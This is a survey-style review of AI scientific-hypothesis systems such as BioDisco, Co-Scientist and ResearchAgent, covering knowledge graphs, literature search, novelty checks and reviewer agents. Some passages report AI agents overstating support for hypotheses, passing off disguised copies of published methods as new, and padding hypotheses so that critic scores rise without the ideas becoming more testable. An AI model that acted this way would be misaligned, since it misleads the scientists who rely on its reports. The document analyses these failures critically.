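The formula has two weaknesses for finding distant ideas. A candidate that has never appeared with one of the entities in *E* gets a score of zero, unless the program replaces zeros with small values. Baek and colleagues say only that they normalize the counts suitably. The program also scores each candidate separately, so it can choose several that mean almost the same thing.

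In one case, the store supplied the terms "CRISPR" and "Drosophila Genetic Reference Panel", a collection of fruit-fly strains for studying genetic variation. ResearchAgent then proposed an idea that linked genetic variability to uses of CRISPR.

### How much the added knowledge helps

Baek and colleagues removed each source in turn and also tried replacing it with random material. The scores below are averages on a five-point scale, apparently given by their GPT-4 judge.

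| Version | Problem | Method | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ResearchAgent | 4.52 | 4.28 | 4.18 |
| No entities | 4.35 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Random entities | 4.41 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| No references | 4.26 | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Random references | 4.35 | 4.16 | 4.02 |
| Neither | 4.20 | 4.03 | 3.92 |

References and entities both helped, but references helped more. Without references, adding entities raised the problem score by only 0.06, compared with 0.17 when references were present. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that a core paper's abstract contains only two or three recognised entities, so the retrieval formula has few inputs.

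Random material produced between a quarter and two thirds of the benefit of the selected material, depending on the source and the part of the idea. Baek and colleagues suggest that the model can filter out noise and still pick up something useful by chance. The judge may also reward any idea that mentions an extra concept. In either case, comparing results with and without a graph overstates the value of the links themselves. SciAgents would need a similar control, in which the agents receive random concepts from the graph with no path between them.

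The benefit also varied between language models. The added knowledge raised the problem score by 0.32 points with GPT-4 and by 0.42 with the small Llama 3 8B, but made almost no difference with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Baek and colleagues suggest that less capable models struggle with complex connections between papers, although Llama 3's result doesn't fit this explanation well.

For BioDisco, the graph's contribution is unknown, because Ke and colleagues always added or removed it together with PubMed. The ablation in *GraphAgents* comes closer to isolating the graph's effect. GPT-5 scored five versions of the system on six criteria, without knowing which version it was judging. Adding the path search and the agent that picks its keywords raised the average score from 4.8 to 5.8 without a Planner, but only from 6.7 to 7.0 with one. With the Planner, novelty stayed at 7, the same score a single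 model got with no sources. The test used only one prompt, so differences of a point may be due to chance. It gives little support to the idea that graph paths make hypotheses more novel.

### What a graph preserves and what it loses

The clearest advantage of a graph is that a person can check it. In *GraphAgents*, each link in the PFAS graph carries the identifier of the passage it came from, so a reader can go back to the original text. A language model's memory has no comparable record of sources. *AI-Supervisor* makes a stronger claim about SciAgents, that the gaps SciAgents finds come from the structure of the graph and not from hallucination. This is true of the path if its links are correct, but a language model extracted those too. The proposal that the agents build on the path can still be wrong even when every link has a source, because those sources support only the individual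 links.

Reducing a passage to a triple also removes conditions that may matter. The tubing in *GraphAgents* needed "thermal stability in range 250–400°C", but the closest node was "temperature stability", with no numbers. The system then proposed a polylactic acid composite with an expected melting point of 180°C, below that range. In the search for paths through silk, the program matched resistance to sterilization with "cryopreservation techniques", which concern freezing, and connected this node to silk through reagents, a digestive enzyme and acidity. Each link may well be true, but the path is not useful for choosing tubing.

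Missing links are hard to interpret. *Can we teach generative artificial intelligence the design language of engineered living materials?* (2026) presents a graph of materials that contain living cells, and warns that a configuration missing from the graph is unreported, not necessarily impossible. A program that looks for gaps could also propose a failed experiment as a new idea. If a laboratory had altered gene A, found that the silk healed wounds no better, and never published the result, the toy graph would look the same. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore calls for systems that preserve negative results and the origin of their data along with their hypotheses.

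### Computing knowledge in advance and keeping it current

Despite these losses, some developers want graphs to replace more of an agent's reading. *Idea2Story*, from January 2026, organises research methods from published papers into a graph before any user asks a question. It argues that reading and summarising the literature again on every run is expensive, takes up much of the model's limited input and makes errors more likely. *SciAtlas*, from May 2026, argues similarly against agents that search at length for each question, and offers a graph of 43 million papers from 26 disciplines, with 157 million entities and 3 billion triples.

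The argument for building a knowledge graph is strongest when many users share it, because the work of building it then helps answer many questions. For a single narrow question, reading 20 relevant papers may take less work and will preserve more detail. Sharing also has a risk, since one wrong triple can affect the results of every user whose path through the graph includes it.

DeepEvidence, an agent for biomedical research, searches several knowledge graphs so that it depends less on any one of them. It combines broad searches for relevant entities with deeper searches that follow chains of relations, and it collects the findings in a new graph of evidence for the question. One graph can fill gaps in another, but the agent has to recognise when two graphs use different names for the same entity.

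Every stored graph also becomes outdated. PrimeKG dates from April 2022, and ResearchAgent's entity store ends in December 2023. *AI-Supervisor* describes the SciAgents graph as static because it isn't updated during research. MedKGent, a 2025 framework, builds a medical graph from PubMed abstracts in order of publication. It strengthens a link when a finding is repeated, and has to resolve conflicts between new and old findings. Dated links would let a developer reconstruct what was known on a given day and test whether a system can anticipate later discoveries.

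## What live literature search and other tools add

A stored graph contains nothing newer than its sources, so a system that needs last month's papers has to search for them during the run. Live search also returns text, which can include the doses, temperatures and cell types that a triple leaves out. But the system has to choose its own search terms and read the results again for every question.

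### How BioDisco searches PubMed

BioDisco's agents reach PubMed through a shared piece of software that Ke and colleagues call the literature interface. A search has five steps:

1. An agent supplies keywords. To evaluate a hypothesis, it adds the hypothesis itself. To revise one, it also adds the feedback behind any low scores.
2. A language model plans the query. It groups keywords with similar meanings and decides how to combine the groups with AND and OR.
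3. The program translates the plan into PubMed's query language. It can look for a term in titles and abstracts or among PubMed's standard subject headings (MeSH), and it can limit the publication dates.
4. If the query finds too few papers, the program relaxes it to find more.
5. An agent summarizes the results for the others. The Background agent writes a paragraph of under 150 words, and its prompt asks for causal or regulatory connections where possible.

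For the GPR153 topic, a query of this kind might look as follows:

`GPR153[tiab] AND ("vascular injury"[tiab] OR neointima[tiab] OR "Vascular System Injuries"[mesh]) AND 2015:2025[dp]`

A paper matches if its title or abstract contains the gene's name, at least one of the vascular terms applies to it, and it was published between 2015 and 2025. If only one or two papers matched, a relaxed query could drop the vascular terms or the dates. That would find more papers, but a smaller share of them would be about the user's question.

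A system can retrieve a paper that anticipates its idea and still rate the idea as novel. In the GPR153 run, the search found a 2025 paper whose title already links GPR153 to vascular damage through YAP/TAZ signalling. The Critic receives the retrieved literature along with the hypothesis, yet it credited this link as new.

Later rounds searched for each major gene in the revised hypothesis and for combinations of them. The last search returned nine distinct articles, including some that earlier searches had found.

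### Web search, databases and AlphaFold in Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist searches the open web at three points, according to Gottweis and colleagues. The Generation agent searches repeatedly, reads the articles it finds and writes hypotheses from its summary of them. The Reflection agent searches when it reviews a hypothesis. The Evolution agent looks for weaknesses in a leading hypothesis, writes queries about them and uses the articles it finds to fill gaps in the reasoning.

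The Reflection agent first reviews each hypothesis quickly, without outside tools, and discards those that are clearly flawed or already known. It does a full review with a literature search only for the rest. To assess novelty, it lists the parts of the hypothesis that are already known and then judges the remaining parts.

One such review concerns KIRA6, a compound that Co-Scientist proposed as a treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia. KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α. The review rated the idea as moderately novel and noted that researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6. This detail is more useful to a scientist than a yes or no because it identifies which part of the idea is new.

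Besides searching the literature, Co-Scientist's agents consult open databases when a research goal has a limited set of possible answers, such as all approved drugs or all known cell receptors of one type. The databases keep the system from proposing something outside the set. In the drug study, the developers restricted Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which still left about 78,000 possible pairs to consider.

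The system can also use specialised AI models such as AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. These predictions can provide evidence that no paper contains, such as evidence about whether a newly designed protein would fold as intended. However, Gottweis and colleagues give one example of AlphaFold's use, in protein design, and don't measure how much it improves the hypotheses. BioDisco has no comparable tool.

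### Background, novelty and assumptions

These systems use literature search for three jobs that need different things from it:

- **Background search** gives the agents material for a hypothesis. Missing one paper usually does little harm if others cover the same findings.
- **A novelty check** looks for earlier work that contains the same idea. Missing one paper can make the result wrong.
- **An assumption check** looks for evidence for and against the claims on which the hypothesis depends. It has to cover each claim separately, including those that the hypothesis leaves unstated.

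An empty search result supports a claim of novelty, but it leaves an assumption without evidence. *BioVerge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that proposes relations between biomedical entities and evaluates its own proposals. Asked about heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, the agent hypothesized that the metals cause the disease through oxidative stress and inflammation. It searched the stored relations for a causal link between the two, found none, and took this as a sign of novelty.

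The agent then looked for evidence that the idea was plausible. A search for articles that covered both entities returned nothing, so the agent dropped the eye disease from its query and found five articles about heavy metals and oxidative stress. Their subjects included cancer, kidney damage, a roundworm and a species of alga, but not the eye. The agent acknowledged that none directly addressed retinopathy, but still declared the hypothesis plausible and gave it 75 out of 100. It had treated the earlier empty search as evidence that the idea was new, but it did not treat this one as evidence that the idea was wrong, and it accepted loosely related papers as support. BioDisco's relaxed queries carry a similar risk if an agent treats the extra papers as direct support.

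### Background from a graph or from the literature

BioDisco's ablation always added search and the graph together, but two benchmarks separate them. Both benchmarks use a fixed collection of papers, so neither tests live search.

The larger benchmark is TruthHypo, from *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built it from PubTator 3.0, a graph of relations that software extracted from biomedical papers. They made relations from papers published before 2023 available to the models, and drew the test questions from relations in papers published after the start of 2024. They removed any test pair that the pre-2023 relations already linked, and kept only relations that more than one paper had reported.

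Each question names two entities, such as a chemical and a gene, and asks how they are related. The model can answer that one increases with the other, that one decreases as the other increases, or that they have no relation. Questions about diseases and genes use "stimulate" and "inhibit" instead. There are 2,024 questions, and random guessing would get about a third of them right.

Xiong and colleagues tested four language models with four sources of knowledge:

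- the model's own training;
- its training and the earlier graph, from which the program extracted chains of links between the two entities and wrote them out as text;
- its training and 32 passages from PubMed, which a keyword-based ranking method selected from articles in the earlier period;
- its training, the graph and the passages together.

The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly.

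| Model | Training only | With graph | With literature | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2 | 43.7 | 44.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0 | 60.2 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.8 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 62.2 | 60.8 | 67.0 |

The graph gave better results than the literature for three of the four models, and adding only the literature slightly lowered the scores of both GPT models. GPT-4o gained about 5 points from the two sources together, though neither made much difference separately. The smallest model did worst when it had both. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of extra context and that smaller ones struggle to combine it with their existing knowledge.

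The literature changed the kind of mistakes the models made, which the overall percentages don't show. GPT-4o on its own recognised 70% of the real connections, whatever their type. This rose to 85% with the graph but fell to 64% with the literature. However, 91% of the connections GPT-4o proposed with the literature were real, compared with 88% without help. GPT-4o mini instead found more of the real connections with the literature, but also proposed more false ones. Developers therefore can't assume that giving a model papers to read will make it propose fewer false connections.

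Literature passages also made the input longer, at about 12,700 tokens per question compared with about 840 for the graph.

The test probably favours the graph, because the correct answers are PubTator relations and the graph gives the model earlier relations in the same vocabulary. The graph and the search draw on the same literature, so the test mainly compares a condensed form of the papers with passages from them. Because both sources stop at the same date, the test leaves out the main advantage of live search, access to newer work. It also uses one simple search per question, without the planning and repeated queries in BioDisco or Co-Scientist.

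BioVerge lets the agent search for itself, but the test is small. Yang and colleagues collected 177 relations involving diabetes that first appeared in 2024. They gave GPT-4o mini access to graph data and 8.9 million PubMed titles and abstracts from before that year, and asked it to propose the relation between two named entities. The table shows the share of its answers that matched the published relation.

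| Set-up | Match (%) |
|---|---|
| Model alone, reasoning step by step | 36.7 |
| Model given relevant triples | 32.2 |
| Model given relevant articles | 43.4 |
| Agent that can search only the graph | 28.8 |
| Agent that can search only articles | 28.3 |
| Agent that can search all sources | 38.4 |

The agent with only the graph and the agent with only articles differed by one question out of 177. Yang and colleagues conclude that all the sources are useful, because removing some of them lowered the score. But the full agent's 38.4% was its best result across four thresholds for when to stop. With the other three thresholds and the same sources, it scored between 31% and 34%, so much of the apparent benefit of combining sources could come from choosing the best threshold.

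Articles helped most when the program gave them to the model directly. The agent had to decide for itself what to look up, and the version in the table typically made only two to four tool calls per question, mostly for structured relations. Access to the literature may help little if the agent rarely uses it or searches badly.

Neither benchmark asks for an open-ended hypothesis like BioDisco's, and the models tested are old. Within those limits, the results don't support the view that search is generally a better source of background than a graph. They suggest that the benefit depends on the model and the retrieval method.

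### Checking whether an idea is new

The evidence for search is stronger when the job is to recognise published ideas. In Co-Scientist's ablation, Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent already published ideas, which should score low for novelty. The agent's average novelty score for them was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

This effect is large because a search can find papers that the model doesn't remember or that are newer than its training data. The result also suggests that the Reflection agent's quick first review, which has no search, will let many known ideas through. That does little harm as long as the full review catches them.

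Gottweis and colleagues describe the benefit more broadly, as preventing "seemingly novel but implausible hypotheses". The novelty scores don't test this, because the published ideas in the set were correct. Because the set contained no new ideas, a reviewer that gave every hypothesis a low novelty score would have done just as well. Ruling that out would require a second set of ideas known to be new.

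Simpler novelty checks count how often two entities appear together in the literature. In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) used this method on 550 paths through a biochemical graph, each leading from an enzyme-related entity to a rare disease. They searched PubMed for the two ends of each path, first under their exact names and then under other accepted names. The check classed 520 of the paths (94.5%) as novel.

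The figure is so high mainly because the check is easy to pass. Most pairs of biomedical entities never appear together in a paper, often because there is nothing to report, so absence from the literature is necessary for a new idea but only a weak reason to pursue it. Three experts who reviewed the paths judged none invalid, but they considered only about 40% to be directly supported at every step. Many of the others passed through nodes with so many links that they can connect almost anything.

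### Overlap that novelty checks miss

Even a check that reads papers can miss an earlier source that describes the same idea in different words. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language technology to assume that AI-generated research had been copied and to search for the original. Reviewers in previous studies had scored such work for novelty without particular reason to suspect copying.

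The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them as new proposals, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the published code from an earlier study by Si and colleagues. Four were examples that Si and colleagues had released, and ten were papers written by The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that corresponds point by point to one or two existing papers. A 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and wrote to the original papers' authors to confirm the overlap.

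After these checks, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. The total rises to 18 (36%) with the cases in which the original authors could not be reached. The confirmed cases included two of the four examples from Si and colleagues and three of The AI Scientist's ten papers, which their developers had chosen to showcase.

One of these examples proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Its method matched a 2023 paper step by step but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly the items in a network are connected. The experts who reviewed the proposal for Si and colleagues had not noticed the source. The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match.

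The program that generated the proposals already had a novelty check. A language model wrote queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and used the results of each search to write the next query. It stopped after ten rounds or 100 papers. The model then picked the ten most similar papers and compared the proposal with each. The check removed only about 1% of the proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi made an easier test to find out where such checks fail. They had GPT-4o disguise each of 480 papers as a new proposal, so that every proposal had a single known source. They then measured how often different methods detected the copying.

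| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives the proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Model searches Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Model relies on its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models were fairly good at recognising a copy when given the original, but their main difficulty was finding it. If the comparison step worked equally well in both cases, the search found the source for roughly 58% of the proposals with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have done better from memory because it had written the disguised versions. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin, detected none of the 36 proposals Gupta and Pruthi tried them on.

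The Semantic Scholar search in this test was limited to five rounds and 50 papers, half of what the original program allowed, so a longer search might have done better. The test also contained only copies, so it doesn't show how often the methods would wrongly flag an original proposal as copied, which matters if a program uses the check to discard ideas.

The experts behind the 24% figure were told to find copying, so they may have seen it too readily, and in four cases the original authors lowered the experts' score by at least two points. Confirmation by those authors reduces this problem, although they may have their own reasons to see their work in someone else's proposal. Human researchers also reinvent existing methods without knowing it, and Gupta and Pruthi did not put human-written proposals through the same process, so it is unclear how much of the overlap is specific to AI.

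None of the five systems took part in this study, and novelty checks may work better in their fields. A biomedical hypothesis usually names genes, drugs or diseases that have standard identifiers, so an old idea is harder to hide behind new vocabulary than in computing. Co-Scientist's reviewer gave low scores to published ideas, which is compatible with Gupta and Pruthi's findings if those ideas kept their original terms. A more demanding test would reword the same ideas and measure how much their novelty scores rise.

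### Checking whether the assumptions are true

Co-Scientist's Reflection agent can break a hypothesis into assumptions, divide these into smaller ones, and assess each one separately from the original argument. This makes a weak step easier to notice, even when the overall argument is persuasive. If an assumption turns out to be false, the agent considers whether the hypothesis depends on it or whether a later revision can fix the problem.

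In the ablation, search raised the average correctness score of the published ideas from 7.4 to 8.46 out of 10. All of these ideas were known to be correct, so a reviewer that had simply become more generous would have produced the same increase.

The other result comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Search raised the reviewer's area under the curve (AUC) from 0.643 to 0.651. The AUC is the chance that the reviewer rates a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The improvement is very small, and this result is the more relevant one for detecting false claims because the test includes wrong answers. But GPQA questions may depend more on reasoning than on recent papers, so search could still help more with real hypotheses.

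Xiong and colleagues tested a more explicit method, called KnowHD. It divides a model's reasoning into individual claims and retrieves evidence for each one from the literature, the graph or both. A language model then decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim. The groundedness score is the share of claims that pass:

groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The groundedness score is the share of an argument's claims that the evidence supports, so an argument with four supported claims out of five scores 80%. On the TruthHypo questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o mini was right 61% of the time with both sources of knowledge. Among its answers scoring above 80%, it was right 73% of the time.

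The score can also help choose between hypotheses. When GPT-4o mini gave five answers to each question and the program kept the one with the best-supported reasoning, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 63.4%, again with both sources. Without outside knowledge in the prompt, a majority vote among the five answers worked slightly better than choosing by groundedness.

Xiong and colleagues also tried the method on open-ended hypotheses, which are closer to what BioDisco and Co-Scientist produce. They formed 54 pairs, each with one well-supported and one poorly supported hypothesis about the same background. Two experts, asked which was more likely to be true, picked the well-supported hypothesis 59% of the time. That is only slightly better than chance, even though the well-supported hypotheses had an average groundedness score of 84% and the poorly supported ones 41%.

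This approach has a basic limit, because the literature can't fully support the central claim of a new hypothesis. A system that always prefers the highest groundedness score will therefore tend to favour cautious restatements of existing knowledge. Xiong and colleagues found well-grounded answers that merely repeated or paraphrased the material in the prompt. A developer could avoid some of this by scoring only the supporting assumptions and testing the central claim by experiment.

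### What the literature leaves out

Gottweis and colleagues warn that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and may miss important earlier work behind paywalls. This is most serious for novelty checks, because a missing paper may contain the idea being checked. Scientists can give Co-Scientist a private collection of papers and data to search, which helps laboratories with their own subscriptions. But they would have to include the right papers in advance, and a novelty check is most useful for finding papers they don't know about.

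PubMed offers free abstracts for many paywalled papers, so BioDisco can at least learn that those papers exist. An abstract usually gives the main finding but leaves out much of the method, which a system often needs to check an assumption.

Negative results can be useful, but they are harder to find because many are never published. One of the drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia was binimetinib. An earlier clinical trial had found that it had limited benefit for heavily treated patients whose cancer had a particular type of mutation, whereas Co-Scientist proposed it as part of the first treatment that patients receive. If the trial had gone unpublished, neither the system nor the scientists reading its proposal would have had a reason to distinguish between the two groups of patients.

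Published papers can also be wrong. Gottweis and colleagues note that the literature is of mixed quality and sometimes contradictory, so the system may pass on findings that nobody can reproduce. Using search for several jobs makes this worse, because the paper that suggested a hypothesis will probably turn up again as evidence for its assumptions. Counting it twice would make one unreliable experiment look like independent support. The developers want future agents to trace each claim to a specific figure or dataset in its source, which would make the repetition easier to notice.

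## Reviewer agents and the refinement loop

A paper found by search can improve a hypothesis only if an agent compares the two and the hypothesis is then revised. Reviewer agents make that comparison. They differ in what they read, which criteria they apply and who acts on their comments.

| Reviewer | What it reads | What it judges | What it returns | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist's Reflection agent | The hypothesis and, in fuller reviews, articles from the web or the scientist's own collection | Correctness, quality, novelty and safety | Several kinds of written review | The program drops failed hypotheses, and other agents use the reviews |
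| ResearchAgent's 15 reviewers | One part of the idea, the parts it builds on, and abstracts of the core paper and its neighbours | One criterion each | A review, suggestions and a rating from 1 to 5 | The writing model revises that part |
| BioDisco's Critic | The hypothesis, the background summary and retrieved papers | Novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability | A score from 0 to 5 and one sentence for each | The Reviewer and the decision module |
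| BioDisco's Reviewer | The Critic's report, the hypothesis and the background | Which scores to improve | Sources to query | The Refiner, which receives the new evidence |

The scripted version of SciAgents has a reviewer but no refinement loop, because the Critic comes last and the user has to act on its suggestions. In their table, Ke and colleagues also list Intelliscope as having a reviewer.

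### Co-Scientist's kinds of review

The Reflection agent's quick first review includes a preliminary safety check. In deep verification, the agent tests a hypothesis one assumption at a time. For the GPR153 hypothesis, it could test three claims separately: that muscle cells in the vessel wall produce the receptor, that the receptor acts on YAP/TAZ, and that YAP/TAZ makes inflammatory genes more active. The whole hypothesis would fail if the muscle cells did not produce GPR153, but a later revision could correct an error about TAZ alone.

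In an observation review, the agent collects experimental findings from relevant articles and considers whether the hypothesis, if true, would account for them better than current explanations do. If so, it appends those findings to the hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues note that this review often finds nothing important, as in their ALS example. Because the review adds only favourable findings, agents that read the hypothesis later depend on the other reviews for contrary evidence.

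In a simulation review, the agent goes through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step and lists ways it could fail. The developers assume that a language model has learned enough about how the world works to predict scientific phenomena.

The Evolution agent then writes revised versions as new hypotheses and leaves the originals in the tournament, so a flawed revision can lose to the hypothesis it was meant to improve.

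### ResearchAgent's criteria

Each of ResearchAgent's reviewers applies a single criterion:

- for the problem: clarity, relevance, originality, feasibility or significance;
- for the method: clarity, validity, rigorousness, innovativeness or generalizability;
- for the experiment: clarity, validity, robustness, feasibility or reproducibility.

Ratings are hard to interpret unless each score is defined, so Baek and colleagues derived definitions from human judgements. Researchers with at least three published papers scored ten ideas on each criterion. GPT-4 was given the ideas and their scores, and wrote a description of each level from 1 to 5. For example, an originality score of 2 means "slight variations from known studies". Five annotators then judged the quality of these descriptions, and two agreed with them strongly and three moderately.

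With the new definitions, the spread of GPT-4's ratings came closer to that of human ratings. Two sets of ratings can have the same spread and still rank the ideas differently, so this doesn't guarantee that GPT-4's ratings favor the same ideas as the researchers' ratings. The definitions come mainly from computer science papers, although ResearchAgent uses them in every field.

### BioDisco's division between judging and fetching

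BioDisco instructs its Critic to score conservatively and give a 5 only when it has no reservations. The Reviewer then selects every criterion with a score of 3 or less. If there are none, it selects one with a score of 4, trying novelty first, then significance, relevance and verifiability. It must request more information in every round, even for a nearly perfect hypothesis. The Refiner may leave the text unchanged if the information doesn't help, and its prompt forbids rewording that brings no real improvement.

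The advantage of this design is that a low score leads to a search for evidence before the hypothesis is rewritten. However, the Reviewer can only request more information and cannot ask for a simpler hypothesis. Co-Scientist's Evolution agent can simplify hypotheses as one of its strategies.

### Whether the GPR153 hypothesis improved

The GPR153 run went through all three cycles. YAP1 in the table is another name for YAP.

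| Version | Proteins named besides GPR153 | Words | Verifiability | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | YAP, TAZ | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First revision | CEBPB, YAP1, EGR1, GSK3B | 31 | 4 | 19 |
| Second revision | CEBPB, YAP1, EGR1, GSK3B | 32 | 4 | 19 |
| Third revision | CEBPB, YAP1, GSK3B, NRF1, CD7 | 37 | 4 | 19 |

The two extra points came with the first revision, when novelty and significance each rose from 4 to 5. This revision usefully named CEBPB as a step between GPR153 and YAP1. A laboratory could test that by removing CEBPB from the cells and checking whether GPR153 still affects YAP1. The Refiner also added EGR1 and GSK3B, but only as pathways that were "potentially" involved.

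In the second revision, the Refiner added no new proteins. It dropped the word "potentially" and linked the four proteins in a "complex signalling cascade", although Ke and colleagues say the new evidence supports only "possible connections" among the genes. In the third revision, it removed EGR1 and added NRF1 and CD7, but did not specify whether either protein strengthens or weakens the effect, so a wide range of experimental results would fit the wording.

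The Critic repeatedly cited complexity when it kept verifiability at 4. In response, the Refiner's last revision added proteins to the hypothesis, and the Critic then gave novelty a 5, citing the number of proteins combined. Under these criteria, a complex hypothesis can gain as much for novelty as it loses for being hard to test.

The first revision probably improved the hypothesis, because it made the mechanism more specific. The next two mostly made it more elaborate, adding links without making the prediction sharper. All three revisions scored 19, and BioDisco returned the last one. If it had broken ties in favour of the shortest text, it would have returned the first. One expert who read the final version still considered it testable, and suggested tracking CEBPB, NRF1 and CD7 while activating or inhibiting GPR153.

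Results varied across other runs. Given a prompt about lung cancer, BioDisco first proposed that high levels of the protein CTLA4 exhaust the T cells that attack a tumour. This is close to textbook knowledge, since approved drugs already block CTLA4. In the refined hypothesis, lactate raises CTLA4 levels through two other proteins, SRPK1 and USP39, and inhibiting either one would restore immunity against the tumour. This version is much more specific and can be tested in a laboratory.

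A hypothesis about the gene FDX1 and cholesterol fared worse. The Refiner added three genes and the phrase "with experimental validation through gene expression analyses and metabolic profiling". Mentioning a test may raise the critic's verifiability score without making the hypothesis easier to test.

### Evidence that revision helps

Baek and colleagues scored ResearchAgent's ideas after zero to four rounds of review. The scores rose at first and levelled off after three rounds. They apparently came from the GPT-4 judge, which uses the same prompts and criteria as the reviewing agents, so they are biased towards revised ideas, as are the scores in BioDisco's ablation. The scores may therefore have levelled off because the ideas had reached the limit of what these criteria can reward, and further criticism might still help.

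Human ratings provide some evidence for BioDisco's loop. Nine experts in cardiovascular medicine and immunology rated ten hypotheses before and after refinement. Ke and colleagues found that refinement clearly improved novelty but did not necessarily make the hypotheses more verifiable. This matches the GPR153 run and the Reviewer's priorities, which put novelty first and verifiability last.

Gottweis and colleagues tested revision partly on GPQA, a set of questions with known answers. In their ablation, the Evolution agent raised precision on GPQA from 70.9% to 75.4%. The agent also raised the average automatic quality score of research hypotheses from 4.7 to 5.6.

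The GPQA result is more convincing, because the agent can't improve it by writing in a style that a judge likes. If precision here means the share of answers that are correct, revision corrected more answers than it made wrong. Some of the gain may come from giving the model another attempt, not from the criticism. GPQA questions also have settled answers, so the result is weaker evidence that revision improves untested hypotheses.

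### How many errors AI reviewers find

A refinement loop depends on the reviewer noticing errors. Gottweis and colleagues measured how well the Reflection agent's reviews separate correct from incorrect solutions, with and without feedback from the Meta-review agent. On a dataset they constructed, the feedback raised the AUC from 0.521, which is close to guessing, to 0.597. On GPQA, it rose only from 0.629 to 0.634. These tests used Gemini 2.0 models, which are much weaker than current ones.

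Evidence on newer models comes from tests of AI peer review. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers with planted errors from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and mathematics. One language model wrote the errors, and another filtered out edits that looked like typing mistakes or were not actually wrong. A reviewing system got credit if it quoted the altered passage and a language model judged that it had identified the error.

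The best combination was OpenAIReview, an open-source system, running on GPT-5.5. It reads a paper one passage at a time and checks each one against the neighbouring text and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims up to that point. The table compares it with GPT-5.5 given the whole paper and a single prompt, on the 24 papers used for the most expensive models.

| Type of error | Example | Single prompt (%) | OpenAIReview (%) |
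|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Reversed cause and effect | 67.0 | 85.2 |
| Claim | A false statement about the results | 67.0 | 83.3 |
| Reasoning | A circular argument | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Local mathematics | A changed sign or number | 45.8 | 47.3 |
| All | | 59.8 | 71.6 |

Reading in stages helped most with errors that a reviewer can recognise only by remembering other parts of the paper. It helped little with catching small changes in formulas. Reviewer3, a commercial system, caught only 26.5% of the errors, but this score may understate its value because it is designed to return a short list of important comments.

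Two other tests that planted errors in papers gave similar results. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted contradictions in papers from AI conferences. When their own system wrote four reviews of each paper, it caught more than 70% of the contradictions in a paper's main claims, and fewer of those in minor details.

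The same system did much worse on real errors. Teo and colleagues also ran it on withdrawn papers and compared its reviews with the stated reasons for withdrawal. It identified the exact reason in 16% of cases and a similar problem in 26%. The difference may partly reflect the choice of papers, since most came from mathematics and physics and the system was built for machine learning. Some withdrawal notices were also vague. But planted errors are probably easier to spot, because human raters found that 34% of a sample of the planted contradictions did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

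AI reviewers may also be weakest at the judgements that matter most for a new hypothesis. Nguyen and colleagues compared comments by humans and AI systems on the same conference papers. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those on novelty and other questions about the paper as a whole. The AI systems concentrated on claims, experiments and mathematics. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting something from the paper. A hypothesis can also have omissions, such as an unstated assumption.

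Finding more errors doesn't reduce a reviewer agent's false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms on papers without planted errors, using a panel to decide which objections were clearly wrong. For most systems, fewer than 10% of objections were clearly wrong. But among the leading systems, 30% of objections about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

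When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public, individual comments received 407 likes and 283 dislikes. False alarms were the most common reason for a dislike, followed by correct comments that the author dismissed and trivial complaints. In a refinement loop, another agent may rewrite a sound hypothesis to satisfy a bad comment that a human author could ignore.

The task in these benchmarks is also easier in one respect, because a paper contains its own data and arguments, and a reviewer can find many errors by comparing one passage with another. A BioDisco hypothesis is a single sentence, and the main danger is that it is wrong about biology, which a reviewer can check only with knowledge from outside the text.

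### When the reviewer shares the author's model

BioDisco's Scientist and Critic both use GPT-4.1, so they share any false claims the model has learned, and the Critic may miss the errors the Scientist tends to make. The Critic can still catch a missing step or a contradiction, because checking a finished sentence is often easier than writing it.

Using a different model for the review should help if models make different mistakes. In Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, six models from six companies, each run in OpenAIReview, together caught 83.3% of the errors. Five of the models together found about two fifths of the errors that the sixth, GPT-5.5, had missed.

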